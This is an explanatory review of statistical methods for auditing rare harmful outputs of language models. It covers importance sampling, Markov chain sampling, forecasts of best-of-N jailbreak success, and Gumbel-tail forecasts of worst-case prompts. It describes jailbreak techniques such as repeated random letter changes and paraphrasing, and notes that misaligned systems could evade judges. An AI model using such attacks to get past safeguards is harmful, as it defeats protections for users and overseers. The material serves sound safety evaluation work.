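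For most requests, 1,000 outputs from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling, and that 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested two models on harmless but leading questions to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

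The estimates were checked against only 10,000 direct outputs per request. When ten of these are harmful, the upper end of the exact binomial interval is about four times the lower end. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful direct outputs, which makes the comparison unreliable for the rarest failures. If the true probability is one in 100,000, a direct sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a failure, and if it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. The test therefore supports the method for probabilities of about one in 1,000 and above, but it can't show whether the estimates are accurate far below one in 10,000, where an auditor would need them most.

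### The same request in other words

A more efficient way to estimate probabilities let Angell and colleagues study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times. The paraphrases were ordinary and not designed to trick the tested model, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. For another request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst paraphrase.

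Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors those that are too high by chance, so these jumps could have been partly a result of the selection. Angell and colleagues checked them with direct sampling, drawing 100 outputs for each wording of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, and an auditor who measures a failure rate of one in a million for one wording has learned little about the rate when another user words the same request differently.

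They also used the estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of tested prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewrites at random and found that forecasts made from 30% of them closely matched the worst-case risk in the other 70%.

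This was a fairly easy test. Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewrites in both parts, so the "new" prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. The elicitation probabilities in both parts also came from importance sampling, so the comparison would not reveal kinds of failure that the altered model missed throughout. The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst prompt tested, because above that level F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero.

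### Precise estimates that are far too low

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions. But almost every individual estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the prompt from the earlier example has two harmful replies instead of one, and the altered model is good at producing only one of them.

| Harmful reply | Probability under the original | Probability under the altered model | Weight |
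|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 8 |

The true elicitation probability is still 0.0001. In 500 outputs from the altered model, reply A appears about 100 times and contributes about 0.00002 to the estimate. Reply B appears in only one audit in 200. In the other 199, the auditor sees about a hundred failures with identical weights and calculates a narrow margin of error around an estimate one-fifth of the true value. When B does appear, its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 160 times the true value, which offsets the underestimates and makes the average across audits correct.

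Blending the two models, as Angell and colleagues did, keeps every output of the original possible, so the estimate does converge eventually. How long this takes depends on how far the altered model is from the ideal one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting the necessary number of samples is roughly $e^D$, where

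$$D=\sum_x p^*(x)\,\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)}$$

and p*(x) is the share of the original model's failures that consist of output x. In the example, D is about 9, which gives about 8,400 samples.

Even 8,400 outputs are too few here, because they would have only an 8% chance of including reply B. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), Beh, Flayac and colleagues derived an exact condition for convergence. Roughly, the number of samples must be much larger than p*(x)/q(x) for nearly all of the original's failures. For reply B, this ratio is 80,000. They also proved that an estimate can fail to converge even as the number of observed failures grows without limit, so many failures in the sample do not show that the estimate is sound.

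Importance sampling works very well when the altered distribution is right. Beh and colleagues analyzed an idealized problem in which the inputs follow a bell curve and everything beyond a flat boundary is a failure. As failures get rarer, direct sampling needs more and more samples, but with the best bell-curve altered distribution, D settles at about 0.42 and the number of samples needed stops growing. If the direction of the alteration is off by a fixed angle, however, D grows without limit. An auditor cannot calculate D from the sample, because p* includes failures that the altered model has not produced.

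Liu, Didier and colleagues showed this kind of error in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They measured how often TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued a story with toxic text. They tuned Angell and colleagues' method to find continuations with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate how often the score reached lower thresholds.

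| Failure means a score of at least | Direct sampling, about a million outputs | Importance sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 in 100,000 | 4.53 in 100,000 | +3% |
| 4.5 | 6.58 in 100,000 | 5.25 in 100,000 | −20% |
| 4 | 12.2 in 100,000 | 7.79 in 100,000 | −36% |
| 3 | 28.9 in 100,000 | 12.1 in 100,000 | −58% |

The close agreement in the top row is partly luck, since the direct estimate is based on only about 46 failures. But the errors in the other rows all have the same sign and grow as the definition of failure widens. The altered model rarely produced the milder failures, so the estimate based on it mostly left them out.

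Liu and colleagues also reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with about 1,000 outputs for each of three harmful requests. The estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. The two underestimates may be due more to the altered model used in this test than to the method, because that model gave harmful replies less often than the original (2.3% against 2.6% for one request, and 1.9% against 3.8% for the other). Importance sampling isn't needed for failures this common, since 1,000 outputs sampled directly would typically have given an estimate within 20% of the true rate.

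An importance sampling estimate still gives an auditor a firm lower limit on the elicitation probability. Because the estimate is never negative and is right on average, it can be at least 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of audits. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower limit, whatever the altered model missed, but no such rule gives an upper limit.

The limit applies to all outputs that the judge flags, including false alarms. Angell and colleagues estimate a flag rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. An auditor could treat that as the rate of harmful replies only if they knew that the judge wrongly flags Phi-4's ordinary refusals even less often, which no feasible test could establish. The judge can also miss harmful outputs, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harm that the judge does not detect.

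### Sampling only the original model

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the model and to compute the probabilities of its outputs. Other methods leave the model unaltered and instead reallocate its computation.

Liu and colleagues adapted one such method, weighted ensemble sampling, from physics. The original model begins many replies at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At regular intervals, the algorithm sorts the partial replies into groups, using the model's internal values at first and the toxicity score later. It copies replies in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting their shares so that each group's total stays the same. Unusual beginnings therefore get more continuations than they would by chance, but the estimate remains unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups.

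The original model writes every reply, so the samples remain valid when the definition of failure changes. In the test with widened definitions, 11 of the 12 estimates from different versions of the method were within 6% of the direct estimates, and the other was 14% too high.

Individual runs were much less reliable than these averages suggest. For a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with a budget of 14,336 samples. The best version of the weighted ensemble averaged close to the right answer, but its standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself. By the usual formula, direct sampling with the same budget has a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000, so it would need only about twice as many samples to match the weighted ensemble. Importance sampling did worse than direct sampling,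 with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a method that needs no access to weights, only a way to have the model continue a partial reply. It is a form of Markov chain sampling, in which each sample is a modified version of the one before:

1. Start with any reply to the prompt.
2. Cut the reply at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
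3. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors higher scores on the property of interest.
4. Repeat many times.

In the long run, the chain visits each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\lambda s}$, where s is the reply's score and λ sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. Dorman and colleagues raised λ in steps, combined the samples from all the steps, and divided out the factor $e^{\lambda s}$ to recover the original probabilities.

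The researchers tested the method on a still smaller TinyStories model, measuring how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. The chains also found a failure that the researchers might not have thought to look for. Some of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this text a high probability even though nothing like it appears in children's stories.

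The estimates for the rarest failures were rough, and some changed by nearly their own size when Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains. A chain can also stay for a long time among similar replies and never reach a different kind of failure. To guard against this, Dorman and colleagues discarded samples from settings where parallel chains disagreed, but this check can't detect a kind of failure that all the chains missed, because they will still agree.

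The method also needs a score that rises gradually. If a judge labels replies only "harmful" or "harmless", the scores give the chain no direction until it reaches a failure by chance. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest, but this again requires the auditor to know roughly what the failures look like. The number of replies needed is another obstacle, since the experiment used about 8 million for a single prompt.

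### When the rare thing is the input

A model can also be completely predictable on each input and fail on only one input in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models and called it low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or computer code. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find tokens that ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method then had a budget of 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

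Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. Importance sampling over inputs uses gradients to find inputs that lead to the chosen token, then weights them by how likely they were to occur at random. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values on random inputs and estimates how often those values would produce the token. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each set of internal values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

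Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two on average, but it has to find at least one input that causes the rare output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can easily estimate the probability that a random input does by treating the output as random. Importance sampling would fail on the cryptographic triggers discussed earlier for the same reason. Activation extrapolation does not need a failing input, but it depends on assumptions about how the model's internal values vary.

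Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined these results and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original scoring rule was undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton had handled this by using the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates, but a real auditor would not have those probabilities.

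Parulekar and Liu replaced the rule with one that gives zero estimates a large but finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also proposed a method that breaks a very rare event into a series of more common steps. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method works through these steps in the space of the model's internal values.

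The best-performing method depended on how errors were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation performed best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

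The benchmark's reference probabilities are also uncertain. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four hits, so the reference value has a typical error of 48%. The new method relies on an assumed distribution of internal values and may count values that no real input can produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore present its results as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as a safety certificate.

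## Can a hundred attempts predict what a thousand would achieve?

An attacker who wants a harmful answer can send the same request repeatedly, with small changes in wording, and needs only one success. Red teams therefore often report the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Each attempt takes one query.

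If each attempt at a given request succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is $1-(1-\theta)^N$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example with θ = 1%, where this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

One widely used test set has 159 requests, so measuring ASR@1000 on it directly takes 159,000 queries. Trying each request 100 times takes 15,900, but the auditor then has to extrapolate.

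### Why one attempt misleads

The success rate at one attempt is the average of θ over the requests, so it doesn't show how θ varies between them. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of the requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance on every request. At one attempt, A looks six times as effective. With more attempts, A stays at 30%, while B overtakes it at the seventh and reaches 99% by the ninetieth.

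*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder reversal of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. One attack used a language model trained to write text that weakens refusals, and the other made random changes to the letters of the request. With one attempt, the trained attack succeeded roughly 27% of the time on average and the random changes 15%, according to the fitted curves. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained attack, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack. A red team that tried each request once would have wrongly concluded that the trained attack was the greater threat from a persistent user.

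### Where the power laws come from

The attack with random changes comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They tried up to 10,000 variations of each request on the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For most models, the results roughly followed a power law:

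$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}.$$

When ASR@N is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had fitted the same kind of curve to the share of problems a model solves in repeated attempts.

Hughes and colleagues also used the curve to forecast the success rate at the full budget of 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, fitting it to only the first 1,000. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

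A power law is surprising here. If each attempt breaks a given request with probability $\theta$, the request survives N attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests follow this exponential decline, and traced the power law to differences between requests. Easy requests break early, so the later part of the curve depends on increasingly hard ones.

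If the values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average share of requests that survive is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^N\,d\theta=\frac{1}{N+1},$$

even though each request on its own follows an exponential. More generally, the survivors after N attempts are mostly requests with θ below about 1/N. If the density of θ near zero is proportional to $\theta^{b-1}$, the share of requests below 1/N is proportional to $N^{-b}$. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a density produces a power law with exponent b, and that, under mild conditions, nothing else does.

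This explains why success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. For that model, at least one attempt at every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no cluster of very hard requests to slow the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty. In that case, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

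### From counts to a forecast

Feng and colleagues based a forecasting method called SABER on this explanation. It assumes that the values of θ follow a Beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. The parameter α determines how the density behaves near zero, and β determines how it behaves near one.

This choice makes the average easy to calculate. Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only changes β to β + N, so the integral has a known form:

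$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, and the approximation is good once N is large. (*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had earlier derived a power law from a Beta distribution in much the same way.)

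Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the unbroken share by $10^{-\alpha}$. In the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, α was 0.16 for the trained attack and 0.37 for the random changes, so a tenfold increase leaves 69% of the unbroken requests standing in the first case and 43% in the second. A larger α means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage, but their formula is clear.)

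The auditor cannot observe θ, only the number of successes k in n attempts at each request. Using k/n in place of θ would be a mistake, because a request with no success in 100 attempts may still have a θ of 0.5%. SABER instead fits α and β to the counts themselves. If θ follows the Beta distribution, the probability of k successes is

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad B(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)},$$

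and the fit chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used this fit, mainly to avoid problems with fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic axes. The points on such a line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line can also predict success rates above 100%. They also proposed using more of the budget on the hardest requests by always trying one with the fewest successes so far. This helped in simulations with a few very hard requests among many easy ones, but on real data they found it hard to separate its effect from that of the better fit.

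Feng and colleagues added an anchor. After n attempts per request the auditor already knows ASR@n, so the forecast can start from there and use only α from the fit:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of the requests within 100 attempts, and the fit gives α = 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.4\times0.1^{0.4}$, or about 84%.

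A small error in α changes this forecast only slightly. It would be 80% with α = 0.3 and 87% with α = 0.5. An auditor may also want to know how many attempts it takes to break 95% of the requests, and that estimate is much more sensitive to α. The same formula gives about 102,000 attempts for α = 0.3, about 18,000 for α = 0.4 and about 6,400 for α = 0.5.

### How close the forecasts came

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, with two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B), three attacks and two automatic judges, which makes 12 combinations. The third attack used a model trained to rewrite requests with a variety of strategies. One judge was a classifier made for HarmBench, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini with grading instructions. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then forecast it from a sample of 100 of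 those attempts per request. The table shows five of the combinations.

| Attack | Model | Judge | At 100 attempts | Forecast for 1,000 | Measured at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Random changes | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
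| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

The mean error over all 12 combinations was 1.66 points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the individual results.) In a separate comparison of budgets, the mean error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request, 1.8 with 100 and 1.3 with 200.

How the auditor divided the budget made little difference to the error. With about 8,000 queries, the mean error was 2.27 points for 40 requests tried 200 times each and 2.15 points for 159 requests tried 50 times each.

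Feng and colleagues compare the 1.66-point error with 12.04 points for a baseline, but the gap is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline treats each request's observed success rate as exact. Under that assumption, a request with at least one success in 100 attempts will almost certainly break within 1,000, and a request with none never will. So the baseline in effect predicts that no more requests will break, and its 12-point error is how much the success rate grew between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

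The average also looks better because half of the 12 true rates were above 97%, which limited how far off the forecasts could be. The share of requests left unbroken is a harder test. In the last row of the table, the forecast for that share was 3.6%, almost three times the true figure of 1.3%.

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so the method usually made the models look safer than they were. But an auditor who just reported the success rate at 100 attempts would have understated the risk by much more, so the method is clearly worth using for a tenfold extrapolation.

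### What a hundred attempts leave open

The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' check of its fit to the counts in nine of the 12 combinations. But a good fit to 100 attempts is weak support for a forecast beyond them. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that counts from n attempts per request reveal only the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to $\theta^n$, whereas the success rate at N attempts depends on the averages up to $\theta^N$. Different distributions can have the same first 100 averages but different later ones, and 100 attempts per request cannot distinguish between them, even with unlimited requests. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly shows that, for a single task, no unbiased estimate of success within k attempts exists with fewer than k samples.

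The results of 100 attempts become less informative the further the auditor extrapolates. The growth between 100 and 1,000 attempts comes mostly from requests whose chance of breaking on each attempt, θ, is between about one in 1,000 and one in 100. Between 10% and 63% of such requests break within the first 100 attempts, so the counts contain information about them. A request with a θ of one in 10,000 survives 100 attempts 99% of the time, so the auditor can hardly tell it from a request that never breaks. It has only about a 10% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts, but it will almost certainly break within 100,000.

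A Beta distribution has no requests with θ exactly zero, so it implies that every request breaks in the end. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example is wrong about this. Of the 40% of requests that survive 100 attempts, a quarter can never break, and the rest follow the power law with α = 0.4. The true success rate at 1,000 attempts is then 78% instead of the forecast 84%. At a million attempts the forecast is 99%, and the truth is 89%. (In practice the unbreakable requests would also lower the fitted α, which would make the first error smaller.)

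Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model for this case, in which a share π of the requests never breaks and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π is difficult because 100 attempts on a very hard request will usually all fail, just as they would on an unbreakable one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) replaces the single Beta distribution with a weighted mixture of several. A mixture can describe a group of very hard requests better, but predicting results beyond the budget still involves guesswork.

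Singh and Singh found that the forecast's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, depends on how one treats problems with no successes. If each gets a small assumed success rate, based on the Jeffreys prior, the Beta forecast understates the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. For a harmful request, the same error would exaggerate the risk.

### Does the exponent stay fixed?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the power law over a longer range and found errors in the other direction. The study used 400 harmful prompts and added random noise to the numbers that represent their text inside the model, which requires white-box access. It fitted several curves to results with up to 100 variations of each prompt, then compared the curves with results for up to 10,000.

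The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two variations to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. Biroli explains this with a different distribution of success rates, in which the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power of N. Forecasts of attack success from a Beta distribution would then be too low at large N, which is the error Feng and colleagues mostly saw.

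On Qwen2.5-7B, the Beta forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.9, and Biroli's curve by about 1.2. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the factors were about 1.7 and 1.2. But the data for Biroli's curve included 300 outputs for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per prompt, so the comparison is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about what 100 queries per request can predict.

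Even the right distribution describes a large population of requests, but a test set is small. Once all but the hardest request have broken, the curve follows that one request and falls exponentially. Biroli suggests that this may explain some reports of exponential growth. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attribute the exponential growth to the attack instead. They found that success grew slowly with the number of samples, but exponentially once they inserted adversarial text into the prompt. If they are right, a curve fitted to one attack may have the wrong shape for another.

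The number of unbreakable requests also depends on the judge. With stricter judges, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 prompts remained unbroken after all 10,000 variations. By the rule of three, even 10,000 failures only show that θ is probably below 0.03% for each of these prompts.

### False alarms and repeated attempts

A judge's false alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. A model that never gave a harmful answer could therefore have a rising success curve, and a forecast could predict that curve accurately without measuring any harm.

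Feng and colleagues used the judges' verdicts both for the forecasts and for the true rates, so the forecasting errors measure how well SABER predicts what a judge will flag. The judges often disagreed. For random changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other, a gap about six times the mean forecasting error. Biroli had people check a sample of flagged outputs from Qwen2.5-3B without seeing the judges' verdicts. They considered only 14% of one judge's flags harmful, and 79% of those from the HarmBench classifier. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged output by hand, which removes most false alarms but takes a lot of work. Their search had stopped at the first flag, so when a reviewer overturned it, the request counted as unbroken although further attempts might have succeeded. Some of their curves flattened out as a result.

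The attempts also have to be able to differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that one of their attacks produced the same text every time and that they had run the target model with its randomness switched off, so their hundred attempts per request were in effect one attempt repeated. Each answer looked normal on its own, so they could not have spotted the mistake by reading answers individually. They turned the randomness back on, repeated the experiment, and now recommend counting the distinct answers to each request.

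All of these forecasts assume that θ stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use the results of earlier attempts, such as an attacker who rewrites a prompt after reading the refusal. If that attacker gets better with practice, θ rises, and a forecast based on independent attempts will be too low.

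## Can a few hundred prompts predict the worst of a hundred thousand?

The forecasts in the previous section concern repeated attempts at the same requests. A deployed model also receives prompts that testers never tried, and one of these may be far more dangerous than any prompt they tested. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to use a much smaller set of prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of these untried ones.

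Even when every output in a test is harmless, each prompt still has some probability of eliciting a harmful one, perhaps only one in a million. This elicitation probability is much higher for some prompts than for others, and the method uses these differences to estimate how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. In Anthropic's summary of the work, Jones and colleagues compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down.

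### The Gumbel-tail method

The method takes its name from the Gumbel law, the limit law for tails with ξ = 0. It has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a more dangerous prompt.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a frequency of about one in 1,000, the second highest about two in 1,000, and so on.
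4. Fit a straight line through these ten scores, plotted against the logarithm of their frequency.
5. Extend the line to a frequency of one in n, where n is the number of deployment prompts, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

If the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. It should fall by a quarter again at each further step, to 5.18 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 3.89 for the one-in-100,000 prompt. The forecast elicitation probability for the one-in-100,000 prompt is therefore $e^{-3.89}$, or about 0.02. An attacker would need about 50 tries on average with the worst of 100,000 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the worst of 1,000.

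If the one-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 0.0013 instead of 0.001, −ln p would fall by 28% per tenfold increase, and the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt would rise to about 0.03. A 30% increase in one measurement would therefore raise the forecast by about 50%.

Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them, but the top ten prompts still depend partly on luck. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the first example, a slope one-third lower would give a forecast of 0.006, and a slope one-third higher would give 0.05.

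The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. With a single logarithm, a straight line through the measurements of 0.0001 and 0.001 would make the forecast rise tenfold at each step, reaching 0.1 for the one-in-100,000 prompt and 10, which is impossible, for the one-in-10-million prompt. Both lines fit the two measurements exactly, but their forecasts for 100,000 prompts differ by a factor of five, so the choice of scale matters as much here as it did for toxicity scores.

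Jones and colleagues use an analogy to explain why the line should be straight on their scale. When developers train a language model with more computing power, its average −ln p for the correct text falls roughly as a power law. Keeping the worst of a growing number of prompts is also a kind of optimization, so −ln p for the worst prompt might follow a power law too. Extreme value theory offers some further support, because if the scores have a tail with ξ = 0, the line straightens far enough out.

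But neither argument shows that the line is already straight at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores. The forecast is too high if the scores approach a ceiling, because the line flattens beyond the test data, and too low if the tail is heavier than the method assumes, because the line steepens. Ten scores are far too few to estimate ξ and tell which case applies.

### Tests on dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw the information out. The researchers discarded prompts that already contained the key term of the answer and ran the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

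In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could compute p for every prompt from the model's token probabilities, without sampling replies, and check the forecasts against the true maximum. They split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

A log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and calculates the expected maximum from it. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.7, or a factor of about 50, and the baseline had 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The table averages the results over the nine deployment sizes.

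| Test prompts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

More test prompts helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than they helped the baseline, probably because the ten highest of 1,000 scores lie further out in the tail than the ten highest of 100. With only 100 test prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, the two methods were about equally accurate.

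The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, and an auditor would not know which forecasts those were.

The Gumbel-tail method tended to err on the safe side. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose bell curve thins out too quickly in the tail. Jones and colleagues point out that both methods are biased, since an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time.

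*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the method tends to overestimate. The highest of 1,000 scores might be a one-in-300 score or a one-in-10,000 score, and on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than one in 1,000. Plotting it at one in 1,000 therefore makes the line too steep, and the method's way of fitting the line makes it steeper still. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast matches the worst score from about 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment contains.

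An auditor can remove this bias by adjusting the assumed frequencies, but the random error is larger. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated it for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891. Even with a perfectly straight tail, the typical error is as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of about 25. They also showed that no forecast of the same general kind that uses only the ten highest scores could bring that factor below about ten.

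### How often, and how much in total

An auditor may also want to know how many prompts are dangerous. Jones and colleagues define the behavior frequency as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. They forecast it by extending the line to the threshold and reading off the frequency there.

This forecast is more sensitive to the slope than the forecast of worst-prompt risk is. In the example, changing one measurement by 30%, from 0.001 to 0.0013, moves the point where the line reaches a probability of 0.5 from about one prompt in 100 billion to about one in 8 billion, a twelvefold difference.

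The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and test sets in which no prompt exceeded the threshold. The probability of a whole sentence was usually tiny, so the researchers measured the probability of its key word given the words before it. The average error of the Gumbel-tail method fell from 0.84 with 100 test prompts to 0.76 with 1,000, while the baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets roughly halved the Gumbel-tail error. Much of that error therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test set, and an auditor with only one test set cannot reduce it by averaging.

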